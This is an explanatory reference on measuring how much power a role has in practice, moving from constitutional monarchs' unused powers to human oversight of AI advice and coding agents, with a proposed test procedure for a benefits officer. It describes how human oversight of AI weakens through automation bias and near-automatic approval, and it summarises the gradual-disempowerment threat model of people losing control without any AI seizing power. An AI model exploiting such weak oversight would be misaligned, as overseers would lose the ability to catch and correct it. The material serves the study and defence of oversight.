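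Monaco's prince has even greater written powers, including the sole right to initiate laws, but his actual power is harder to judge. Anckar points out that one party or another loyal to the prince has always dominated parliament, so there have been few conflicts, and nobody knows what would happen if a hostile majority challenged him.

Bhutan is the best substitute in a comparison that does use V-Dem's ratings. Its king had power in all four of Anckar's areas, while the British monarch had power in none of them.

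### Belgium's 0.75

*V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) scores the head of government's power over ministers relative to the head of state's. The score is 0 if the head of government has less power, 0.5 if the two have equal power and 1 if the head of government has more. A special value of 0.75 applies only to Belgium from 1 January 1900 to 9 August 1960, and the codebook does not explain it.

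The value of 0.75 suggests that the prime minister was stronger but the king still mattered. The king might have had a modest say every year, or an equal say in half the years and none in the rest, which also averages 0.75. The value could also reflect uncertainty about whether the two were equal or the prime minister was stronger.

Davidsson (2025), in *How Parliamentarism Developed in Western Europe*, gives a much more detailed picture. Davidsson used historians' accounts to record how governments ended in 11 countries, and whether the head of state forced them out, protected them from parliament or started a dissolution. In Belgium, the king's power came and went:

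- In 1932, King Albert I asked the prime minister, Jules Renkin, to read parliament a royal note denouncing the government's own policies. Renkin had a majority but resigned rather than do it.
- In 1939, King Leopold III got an outgoing prime minister to countersign a dissolution, then used it to stop his successor from rebuilding a government.
- In May 1940, Leopold asked the next prime minister, Hubert Pierlot, to resign. Pierlot withheld his countersignature and stayed in office.
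- In 1950, the regent, Prince Charles, dissolved parliament to block a coalition that opposed Leopold's return to the throne.
- In 1960, King Baudouin asked Gaston Eyskens to resign. The whole government refused, and the king failed.

The score of 0.75 ends in the year of Baudouin's failure, which may be why V-Dem chose that date. But V-Dem gives 1939 and 1940 the same score, although the king got his way in only one of those years. The outcome depended on whether a minister would sign, which is why a power that needs a countersignature scores 2 rather than 3 in the Danish table.

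V-Dem's other ratings give yet another result. In Anckar's study, which used them, Belgium's king counts as having power only in 1918 and 1959. He does not count as having power in 1932, 1939 or 1950, even though Davidsson found that the head of state removed a government or dissolved parliament in each of those years.

Davidsson turned the events into a yearly probability that the government in office would *not* experience royal or presidential interference. The model works with a number α, which changes over time:

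αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + εₜ

probability = exp(α) / (1 + exp(α))

An α of 0 means a probability of 50 percent, and an α of 2 means 88 percent. The random term ε lets α change over time, and each new event raises or lowers it. If governments keep ending without interference, the probability approaches 1. The model dates the establishment of parliamentary government in Belgium to the 1950s, while earlier researchers dated it to the 1840s.

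This handles a disputed case better because it shows both the changes and the uncertainty. But it estimates whether a head of state is likely to interfere, not whether an attempt would succeed.

### Powers unused for generations

Ginsburg, Rodriguez and Weingast write in *The Functions of Constitutional Monarchy* that a British monarch last refused to approve a law in 1707. On one view, this power no longer exists, because everyone has long planned on the monarch signing, and a refusal would probably lead parliament to change the rules or remove the monarch. On another view, the power remains available for an emergency, and its long disuse shows only that no emergency has been serious enough to require it.

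Belgium gives some support to the second view. For about 25 years after 1846, its monarchs played no part in ending governments. Then, in 1871, Leopold II demanded that the prime minister drop some ministers, and the government resigned.

Politicians sometimes act as if powers fade with disuse. When President Relander of Finland dissolved parliament in 1929, he argued that it was good for parliament to know that his right to do so existed "not only on paper but also in reality".

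Long disuse of a power can be weak evidence that the monarch has lost it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious crisis has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and that a monarch who still had the power would use it in half of them. The chance of use is then 1 percent a year, and the chance of 50 years without use is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If the power had gone, 50 years without use would be certain. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should therefore raise the chance that the power has gone from 50 percent to only 1 / (1 + 0.61), or about 62 percent.

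A failed attempt to use a power is much stronger evidence that the power has gone than a year without an attempt. If an attempt would fail 20 percent of the time when the power still exists and every time when it has gone, one failure raises the probability that it has gone from 50 to 83 percent. It would take about 160 years without an attempt to raise it as much.

The Belgian king's power to block laws was tested in 1990, when Baudouin refused on grounds of conscience to sign a law legalising abortion. The government declared him temporarily unable to reign, the ministers signed the law themselves, and parliament restored him to his duties the next day. This is strong evidence that a Belgian king cannot block a law that government and parliament both want. It is weaker evidence of what a king could do in a crisis in which they disagree or parliament cannot meet. Anckar's data show the Dutch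 monarch as powerful in 1945 because parliament was not yet working after the German occupation.

Ginsburg and colleagues offer a different argument for why monarchs may matter in a crisis. They assume that the monarch has no power at all but can mediate between two parties that are close to a violent conflict. If the parties fight, each pays a cost *c*, and one of them wins everything, worth 1, with probability *p*. That party therefore expects *p* − *c*. The monarch finds a settlement worth *S* to it with probability *q*, and the party pays *R* towards the cost of the monarchy. In a crisis with a monarch, it expects

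*q*(*S* − *R*) + (1 − *q*)(*p* − *c* − *R*)

In a crisis, having a monarch is better than having none if *q*(*S* − (*p* − *c*)) is greater than *R*. For example, if *p* is 0.5, *c* is 0.2, *S* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.5, *R* must be below 0.1. Ginsburg and colleagues call this "crisis insurance". The model shows why parties might want to keep a monarch, but it assumes that mediation can work and does not explain why anyone would listen to the monarch.

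In Anckar's study, Spain's monarch has had no significant powers since 1978. Yet when soldiers stormed parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos ordered the armed forces to support the constitution, and the coup collapsed. This need not contradict the study, whose questions cover ministers, laws, policy and elections, but not whether the army would obey the king. He also succeeded partly because of his personal standing with officers as Franco's chosen successor, so another monarch might have failed.

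Researchers could also ask experts about specific situations instead of asking whether a monarch "has" a power. For example, they could describe a prime minister who has lost an election but refuses to resign, then ask whether the monarch could dismiss the prime minister, who would have to carry out the order and whether those people would obey. The experts could then answer the same questions for an ordinary year with a stable majority. If they expect the monarch to fail in both situations, the monarch has probably lost the power. If they expect the monarch to succeed only in the crisis, the monarch should have two scores, because an average would be wrong for both situations.

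## How much people decide when AI advises them: the evidence

A judge who receives a computer's risk score and a programmer who approves an AI agent's commands are in much the same position as the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. Both can overrule the system, but they may have less information about the case than it has. Researchers investigate how much such people actually decide by counting how often they override recommendations, running trials in which only some cases come with a recommendation, and studying what people do when the recommendation is wrong.

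### Override rates in courts and job centres

American courts are among the most closely studied offices where AI advises the people who decide. Many use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that judges followed the PSA 70 percent of the time, an override rate of 30 percent.

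Clerks in Polish job centres overruled the computer much less often than the judges did. From 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks had the right to change a profile, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz found in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Both groups had the formal power to overrule the computer, so the difference must come from something else, such as how much time they had, how good the recommendations were or the consequences of rejecting them.

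Neither rate shows how much influence the computer had, because people often agree with a recommendation that they would have reached anyway. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) deals with this by giving each judge a default decision, the one the judge would make without a score. The judge's responsiveness, *J*, is then the probability that a judge who sees the score simply adopts the recommendation. If *a* is the share of cases in which the default happens to match the recommendation, then

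agreement = *J* + (1 − *J*) × *a*

Suppose that judges agree with the tool in 70 percent of cases and so override it in 30 percent. If they would have agreed in 60 percent of cases without seeing it (an invented figure), *J* is 0.25 and the tool changes only 10 percent of decisions. If they would have agreed in 30 percent, *J* is 0.57 and the tool changes 40 percent of decisions, although the override rate is the same.

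A high override rate also does not mean that people are using good judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90 percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen the cases at random. The other 10 percent outperformed it. Such estimates are difficult because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. But they suggest that many judges have real power over the outcome and use it badly.

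### Approving and interrupting software agents

An AI agent takes actions itself, such as running code or sending messages, so the person in charge often supervises many small steps instead of deciding on one recommendation. The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it asks the user to approve each action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93 percent of these requests.

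That figure probably understates how much users let through, because they can also turn on full auto-approval, which stops the requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (each running from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5 percent for new users.

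Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check every step beforehand and experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not every interruption is a correction. In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrected the agent. In another 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and sometimes people had all the help they needed. If the 32 percent also holds for experienced users, they supplied context or corrected the agent in roughly 3 percent of turns. Experience may not explain the whole difference, because people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

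Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. A falling intervention rate can therefore mean that there is less to correct. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions reports average use of 20 hours a week. At that level, reading every request closely would also take up much of the time that the agent saves.

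People were less involved when AI agents did more complex work. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models, and 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This pattern is a problem for measuring power, because an average over all actions gives most weight to the small ones.

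These numbers come from a single company, and nearly half of the actions in the sample were software engineering. The true share with human involvement may be higher, because Anthropic could not see reviews that took place later in customers' own systems. Claude, the model behind the agent, classified the actions and the reasons for interruptions. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but its researchers could not read the underlying conversations because of privacy rules. The phrase "in the loop in some way" covers both people who rewrite the agent's plan and people who click "approve" without reading.

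### What counts as contributing

The same difficulty affects a much-quoted figure from Google DeepMind. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The source is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models. The report concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that "humans remain involved".

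"Steer or contribute" could include choosing the task, writing the instructions, correcting a draft, writing some of the code or approving the finished change. These give a person very different amounts of power. A person who decides what to build may control the result without writing any code, but has almost no control when approving a change they don't understand.

Some evidence suggests that approval alone did not count as a contribution. Google's developers review AI-generated code, which made up 75 percent of the company's new code according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. If every review counted as a contribution, the figure for DeepMind should have been close to 100 percent. This is only an inference, since the 75 percent covers all of Google and DeepMind may have different rules. If it is correct, a person may well have reviewed the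 remaining 12 percent.

A one-line fix and a redesign of a whole system can each count as one code change, so 88 percent of changes could involve much more or much less than 88 percent of the important decisions. A record of who took part also does not show whether a change needed a human. To establish that, Google would have to let the AI complete a random sample of changes alone and compare the results.

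Even a careful reviewer may be losing control as the volume of code grows. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes reviewers with far more code to check, which nobody understands because nobody wrote it. One employee listed delays in human review among the new bottlenecks. The delays are mildly reassuring, because reviewers who approved everything unread would not cause them. But Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a superior with more subordinates checks each one less, and the same pressure exists when one reviewer checks the output of many agents.

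### Trials that show or hide the recommendation

An experiment can measure how people would have decided without the computer's recommendation, which counting overrides cannot do. Researchers randomly choose the cases in which the decision-maker sees the recommendation, then compare decisions in those cases with decisions in the rest.

Imai and colleagues found that showing a judge PSA risk scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, according to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). Only one judge took part, so the result is weak evidence about other judges. The judge might have ignored the scores, already agreed with them, or become stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, so that the changes cancelled out in the average. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise conclude in a wider review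 that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes the most informative trial, which took place at a child protection agency in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have a few minutes for each report and investigate about 30 percent. For a random part of a sample of 4,681 reports, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. About 170 workers took part. They didn't have to consult the score or follow it, but the teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

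Children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, and the teams didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that having the score spared the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation and on what had changed at home.

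An override rate would have captured almost none of this. Anyone who checked whether high scores led to more investigations would have concluded that the tool had no influence, even though it had changed how the teams thought about the cases. The workers also kept control, because they used the score as one piece of information among several and reached decisions that the score alone would not have produced.

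Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This is less certain than the fall in injuries because, for legal and practical reasons, they couldn't let the algorithm decide by itself, so they estimated its performance indirectly. The effect on racial disparities is also uncertain because Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample. Workers with the tool investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, whom the agency had otherwise investigated at unusually high rates.

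A trial that gives judges a score in only some cases may not predict how they will decide once every case has one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* considers judges who respond more to recommendations the more often they see them. A judge who gets a score in half the cases still decides the other half unaided, and may carry habits from one half into the other. The trial would then underestimate the tool's influence after full adoption.

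Many decisions, such as selective college admissions, also have no later outcome that shows who was right. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a field experiment designed for such decisions. It keeps the application and the reviewer the same and varies which of two equally defensible algorithmic inputs the reviewer sees. If the reviewer's decision changes with the input, an arbitrary technical choice has helped to decide the case. This tests how far the algorithm sways people without requiring a correct answer, but it cannot show whether the algorithm's influence made their decisions better or worse.

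### When the recommendation is wrong

Many rules on government algorithms rely on a person to catch mistakes. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable.

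Override rates don't measure how well people catch bad recommendations. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and two people each refuse 70. Both have an override rate of 7%, but one catches 45 of the harmful requests and the other only 3. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which recommendations were wrong, and the surest way is to insert the errors on purpose.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

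| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups of radiologists looked equally competent when the AI's suggestions were correct. The most experienced radiologists were much more independent, but this showed only when the suggestions were wrong, and even they then gave the right rating less than half the time.

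Training does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 percent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points, which is serious but also means that the doctors resisted much of the bad advice.

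These experiments show whether a person can catch an error in a test, which may differ from whether they would catch it at work. Doctors reading written cases cannot examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. They may also take less care because no patient suffers if they are wrong. On the other hand, it is easier to become suspicious when 30 or 50 percent of the recommendations are wrong than when 1 percent are. A radiologist who has seen several hundred correct suggestions in a row could well be less alert than those in the experiment.

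A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a more realistic test. The county's child-welfare staff used a risk score to decide which hotline calls to investigate, and for a time the system miscalculated some of the scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff, who did not know about the fault, were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. According to the summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, it helped that the system had miscalculated information about families' earlier contact with child welfare, because staff could look up the correct records themselves.

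The radiologists could also look at the mammogram, so access to the evidence doesn't fully explain the difference. But the Allegheny staff had a source that could directly contradict the score, and the authority to act on it. The tool's errors were also easier to notice, because a high score for a family with little history looks odd, while a wrong rating for an ambiguous shadow on an X-ray does not.

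When researchers insert errors into a system's advice, they usually test whether people act on bad advice, which is called an error of commission. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an office where people look only at the cases the computer selects, errors of omission could be more common, and no override rate would include them because there was no recommendation to override.

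### Loss of skill

People can correct an AI system only while they can do the task, or at least judge the result, without it. The most direct evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that may become cancer. AI systems can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

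In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

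Other explanations are harder to exclude because the study was not randomised. Once the centres had an AI system, they may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for the unassisted examinations. The detection rate in those examinations would then fall even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The association remained after statistical adjustment for differences between the examinations, but the adjustment could account only for recorded differences. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when they knew the AI would not prompt them, which would be easier to reverse.

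Beginners may gain from the same technology. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, so one unusually good trainee could account for much of the difference. The two findings are compatible, since a system that points out adenomas may teach a beginner what to look for while letting an expert look less carefully.

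Randomised trials found that AI raised detection rates in colonoscopy, but more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports a prospective trial of how doctors' own detection changes over time. If the benefit in ordinary use is small, even a modest loss of unaided skill from relying on AI could outweigh it.

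### When following the advice makes sense

Accepting most recommendations can be the right choice, as it is for the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, a person working alone is right in 80, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases, and the system will be right in 18 of these. The person would therefore get 90 decisions right instead of 80 by always accepting the recommendation.

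The person can do better than either by choosing carefully when to overrule the system. If she overrules it in 5 of the 8 cases where she is right and in only 2 of the 18 where she is wrong, the total rises to 93. She also approves 93 percent of the recommendations, the same rate reported for users of Claude Code. A high approval rate can therefore look like rubber-stamping even when supervision is excellent, although the rate alone does not show that it is.

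How well people can choose depends on what information they have that the system lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the information available to a judge into recorded facts that the algorithm also has, relevant facts that only the judge can see, such as signs of remorse, and noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. Overrides based on relevant facts that only the judge can see improve decisions, while those based on noise make them worse. A systematic review that they cite found that pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, so judges should have plenty of room to improve on them. Yet most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made decisions worse, so noise apparently influenced them more than relevant facts that only they could see.

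The Colorado social workers were better placed because they knew what the caller had just reported, while the score came from past records, so the two could provide different information. The workers also discussed every case as a group, and Grimon and Mills think this may have helped.

Research finds that people combine their own judgement with an algorithm's sensibly in some ways and poorly in others. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Snyder and colleagues showing that people rely on algorithms more when the algorithms outperform humans on average and when time is short. But Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to blend the two judgements, so they rely too much on the algorithm when their own information is valuable and too little when it isn't.

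When a decision depends on what a person values, an adviser's accuracy is not a reason to defer to it. In *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users were handing over their judgement. Some users, for example, asked for complete messages to partners or relatives and appeared to send them word for word. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for this kind of harm, though the rate was higher on personal subjects such as relationships. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. The transcripts cannot show how many people later regretted what they did, or would have done the same without advice. But the ratings suggest that satisfaction is a poor measure of control, since people may be pleased with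 an arrangement in which they decide very little.

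## How to measure the gap for a human role in an AI-assisted institution

An office that decides thousands of AI-assisted cases a year is easier to study than a president, who can't be asked to dismiss a government as a test. In such an office, a researcher can change a recommendation, stage a shutdown or reopen a closed case and observe what happens. The researcher can list the powers that a role has on paper, test each one, estimate how far the AI system's recommendations decide the outcome, and report the results separately for each power.

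Deliberate errors and randomly assigned recommendations are established methods. This reference proposes its own list of powers, tests for powers other than refusal, test for revocable delegation and format for reporting results. The full procedure is untested.

### What the role may do on paper

The researcher starts by choosing one role, one kind of decision and one date. The date matters because a supplier can update an AI system overnight, which may change what the person in that role can do in practice even if the rules stay the same.

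| Power | What to look for in the rules | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Whether a decision can take effect without the person's signature | Leave test files unsigned and see whether anything happens |
| Refuse | Whether a refusal needs a reason or a supervisor's consent | Insert wrong recommendations and count the corrections |
| Reopen | Time limits, and who may reopen a file | Reopen closed test files and try to restore the original position |
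| Set the agenda | Who chooses the files and their order | Ask for files that the system did not select |
| Obtain information | Access to original documents, not just summaries | Request a missing document and time the answer |
| Change the system's instructions | Who may alter its rules, thresholds or prompts | Request a harmless change and check the output |
| Suspend the system | Who may stop it, and for how many files | Stop it without warning and time the result |
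| Replace the system | Contract terms and ownership of the data | Run part of the office by hand or on another system |

The rules may be in statutes, job descriptions or the contract with the supplier. Software permissions count as practice. If a job description lets an officer refuse a recommendation but the software offers no way to do so, the officer has a formal power they cannot use.

Several people may share these powers, so the researcher should also record what the manager, the ministry and the supplier can do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It notes that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, and that one group can be in control while another is not. For example, an officer may have almost no say over individual claims while the ministry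 still decides who is entitled to benefits.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the EU, some of the formal powers will come from article 14 of the AI Act. It covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for judging who is eligible for essential public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes the amendments of July 2026, such a system must enable the people who oversee it to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

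- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor how it works
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

These duties do not apply yet. The law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those for benefits. The date for systems covered by the EU's product safety laws is 2 August 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities, which may give older systems until August 2030. A researcher who scores a benefits office today should therefore record article 14 as future law.

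Even when the article applies, it will cover only the items on the list about refusing, stopping and understanding, not who chooses the files, who may change the system's instructions or who may replace the system. It mainly concerns how suppliers design the system, so the officer's authority to refuse has to come from other law or the office's own rules.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

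Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that national or EU law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. These exceptions must come with safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

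Having someone sign every decision is not enough to stop the decisions from being "solely" automated, according to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD). The AEPD expects the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details secret and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

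The court found that calculating the score could itself be the decision, because the term "decision" is broad enough to include a score, SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the score affected OQ significantly, since lenders drew "strongly" on it. The court reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA could escape article 22, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies.

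The ruling turns a legal question into one of measurement, but the court did not measure the score's influence itself. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's statement that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judgment sets no percentage. A high refusal rate is also weaker evidence of the score's influence than a trial that varies the recommendation at random.

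The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it does not automatically settle cases where a benefits office uses its own system. In those cases, the main legal issue is more likely to be whether the officer's review is genuine, which the same trial would help to answer.

### A worked example: the benefits officer

In this example with invented figures, a benefits officer decides each claim after seeing an AI system's recommendation to grant or refuse it. In her normal work, she overrides 3 percent of recommendations. When researchers insert 100 wrong recommendations, she corrects 22. They also give her 200 simulated claims with randomly assigned recommendations. She grants 94 of the 100 claims recommended for approval and 8 of the 100 recommended for refusal.

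The 3 percent shows only that she can refuse a recommendation and sometimes does.

She caught 22 of the 100 seeded errors, with a 95 percent interval of about 15 to 31 percent, so she misses most mistakes of the kind the researchers inserted. Her catch rate and override rate together also help show whether she improves on the system. She overrides 300 recommendations in 10,000 files. If she catches real errors as often as seeded ones and the system is wrong in 500 files, she corrects 110 errors and replaces 190 right answers with wrong ones. The office then makes 580 mistakes, 80 more than if she had accepted everything. If the system is wrong in 1,000 files, she corrects 220 errors and introduces 80, so the office makes 860 mistakes instead of 1,000. She does better than automatic acceptance only if the system is wrong in more than about 7 percent of files.

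The random recommendations show how far the system decides the outcome. For each file, there are four possible ways she could behave:

- grant the claim whatever the system recommends
- refuse it whatever the system recommends
- follow the recommendation
- do the opposite of the recommendation

If a recommendation never pushes her toward the opposite decision, the 8 percent of claims she grants when the system recommends refusal are claims she would grant anyway. The 94 percent she grants when it recommends granting include those claims plus the ones where she follows the system. The recommendation therefore determines the outcome in 94 − 8 = 86 percent of files. She would refuse the remaining 6 percent whatever the system recommended.

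The assumption could be wrong, for example if she distrusts the system on one type of claim and does the opposite of what it recommends. If she does this in 2 percent of files, she must follow the recommendation in 88 percent to produce the same results, so the recommendation makes a difference in 90 percent. Apart from sampling error, 86 percent is therefore the lowest share of files in which the recommendation can have made a difference. With 100 files in each group, the 95 percent interval runs from about 79 to 93 percent.

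The system changes fewer than 86 percent of her decisions, because it often recommends what she would have done without it. The model of responsiveness in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* gives a rough estimate of how many it changes. If she adopts the recommendation automatically in 86 percent of files, she uses her own judgement in the other 14 percent. Her real override rate of 3 percent then implies that her own judgement differs from the recommendation in 3 / 14, or about 21 percent, of files. She overrides the recommendation in 3 percent of all files, so the system changes her decision in the remaining 18 percent. This assumes that she treats simulated and real files alike. A third group of files without any recommendation would test the estimate directly.

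Researchers should also check the results against each other. A random recommendation is wrong about half the time, so about 100 of the 200 simulated files contained an error. She overrode only 14 recommendations, so she corrected at most about 14 percent of those errors, compared with 22 percent of the seeded ones. The difference could be chance, or the seeded errors may have been easier to spot. Researchers should grade the difficulty of both sets beforehand, because following advice on a borderline claim is less worrying than following it when the evidence clearly contradicts it.

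### Reporting a profile

The officer's remaining powers need their own tests. Her profile might look like this:

| Power | On paper | In practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Alone | Works | All 20 unsigned test files stayed open |
| Refuse | Alone | Weak | Corrects 22% of seeded errors (15–31%); recommendation decides 86% of simulated files (79–93%) |
| Reopen | Within 60 days | Works slowly | Restored 9 of 10 test files, after 12 days on average |
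| Set the agenda | None | None | The system selects every file |
| Obtain information | Any record | Unreliable | 6 of 10 documents arrived before the deadline |
| Change instructions | May propose changes | No sign of an effect | The ministry adopted 0 of 5 proposals |
| Suspend | For one file | Works | Stopped the system in all 10 tests |
| Replace | None | None | The ministry holds this power |

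A single total would hide the most important result, which is that the officer's power to stop the system at any time does not make up for missing most of its errors. She will stop it only if she notices a problem. The profile also separates a power she lacks on paper, such as setting the agenda, from one that fails in practice. A rule change could give her the first, but the second may require more time, better information or training.

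Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the ministry adopted 45 percent of proposals in the long run, it would still reject five in a row about one time in twenty. It is therefore safer to describe five rejections as "no sign of an effect" than as "no power".

### What single decisions miss about an institution

An officer may control her own files in an institution where people have lost most of their influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over whole societies in a similar way, without any AI system seizing power. States and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it cannot ignore them completely. If AI systems did most of this work, the government would have less reason to listen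 to people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens.

They expect losses in one area to spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics. If the state taxes AI profits to support people without jobs, it protects their income but gains economic leverage over them. Elections could continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

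The tests of the benefits officer would miss much of this. She could correct every seeded error while applying eligibility rules that an AI system drafted and no minister understood, because the test counts a decision as correct if it follows the rules. The tests also don't measure the power that staff have together. A government that wanted to cut off a group's benefits unlawfully might need the cooperation of 500 officers. If AI reduced their number to 20, the government could overcome a refusal to cooperate much more easily, even if each remaining officer had more control over individual files.

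Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for whole societies, such as AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the complexity of legislation. These are only indirect signs. People can write incomprehensible laws without any help. For a single institution, a researcher could add:

- who drafted the rules that the system applies
- the share of files that no person opens
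- how many staff would have to refuse before the work stopped
- whether decisions change as promised after voters elect a new government

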